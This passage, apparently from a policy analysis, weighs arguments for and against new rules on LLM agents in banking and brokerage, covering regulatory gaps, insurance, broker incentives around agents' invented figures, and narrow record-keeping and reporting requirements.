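One argument for new rules is that the existing ones leave a gap. The OCC framework addresses agents but doesn't bind banks, and the market access rule, which does bind brokers, doesn't require them to check an agent's reasoning. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, objects that bankers have to work out the risks of agents for themselves. It also warns that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in cover for generative AI, so a bank or broker that has to pay for an agent's mistake may not be able to recover the cost from its insurer.

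The contracts also weaken the incentive to prevent mistakes. In the earlier example, invented figures cost customers an average of about $12 per trade. Suppose a broker could catch 80% of these mistakes with a source check that costs 10 cents per trade. The check would save customers about $9.60 per trade, but the broker would pay for it. The broker might still add the check to attract customers or protect its reputation, but its contract gives it no direct financial reason to do so.

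One argument against new rules builds on the OCC's point that risk depends on what a system can do, not on how sophisticated it is. A rule written for LLM agents would not have covered Knight Capital's router, which had no LLM, but existing duties cover both. LLM agents also change quickly, and the previous guidance on models stayed in place for 15 years, so a detailed rule could soon require controls that no longer fit the technology.

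There is also little evidence of losses to base a rule on, either from stock trades based on invented figures or from agents acting in bank accounts. But such losses are hard to find if nobody has to record or report them, and the bankers in Wolters Kluwer's survey most often felt unprepared to report AI failures.

The evidence therefore supports narrow rules better than a broad law on agents. Regulators could require firms to keep the tool replies behind an agent's actions and report serious errors, which would show how often false figures cause losses. For outside agents, the record-keeping duty would have to cover the AI company or the customer, because the broker never sees most of the tool replies. Regulators could also clarify when Regulation E treats an agent's transfer as authorized. They have already privately indicated that the law on authorization and liability may need clarification,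 according to National Law Review.
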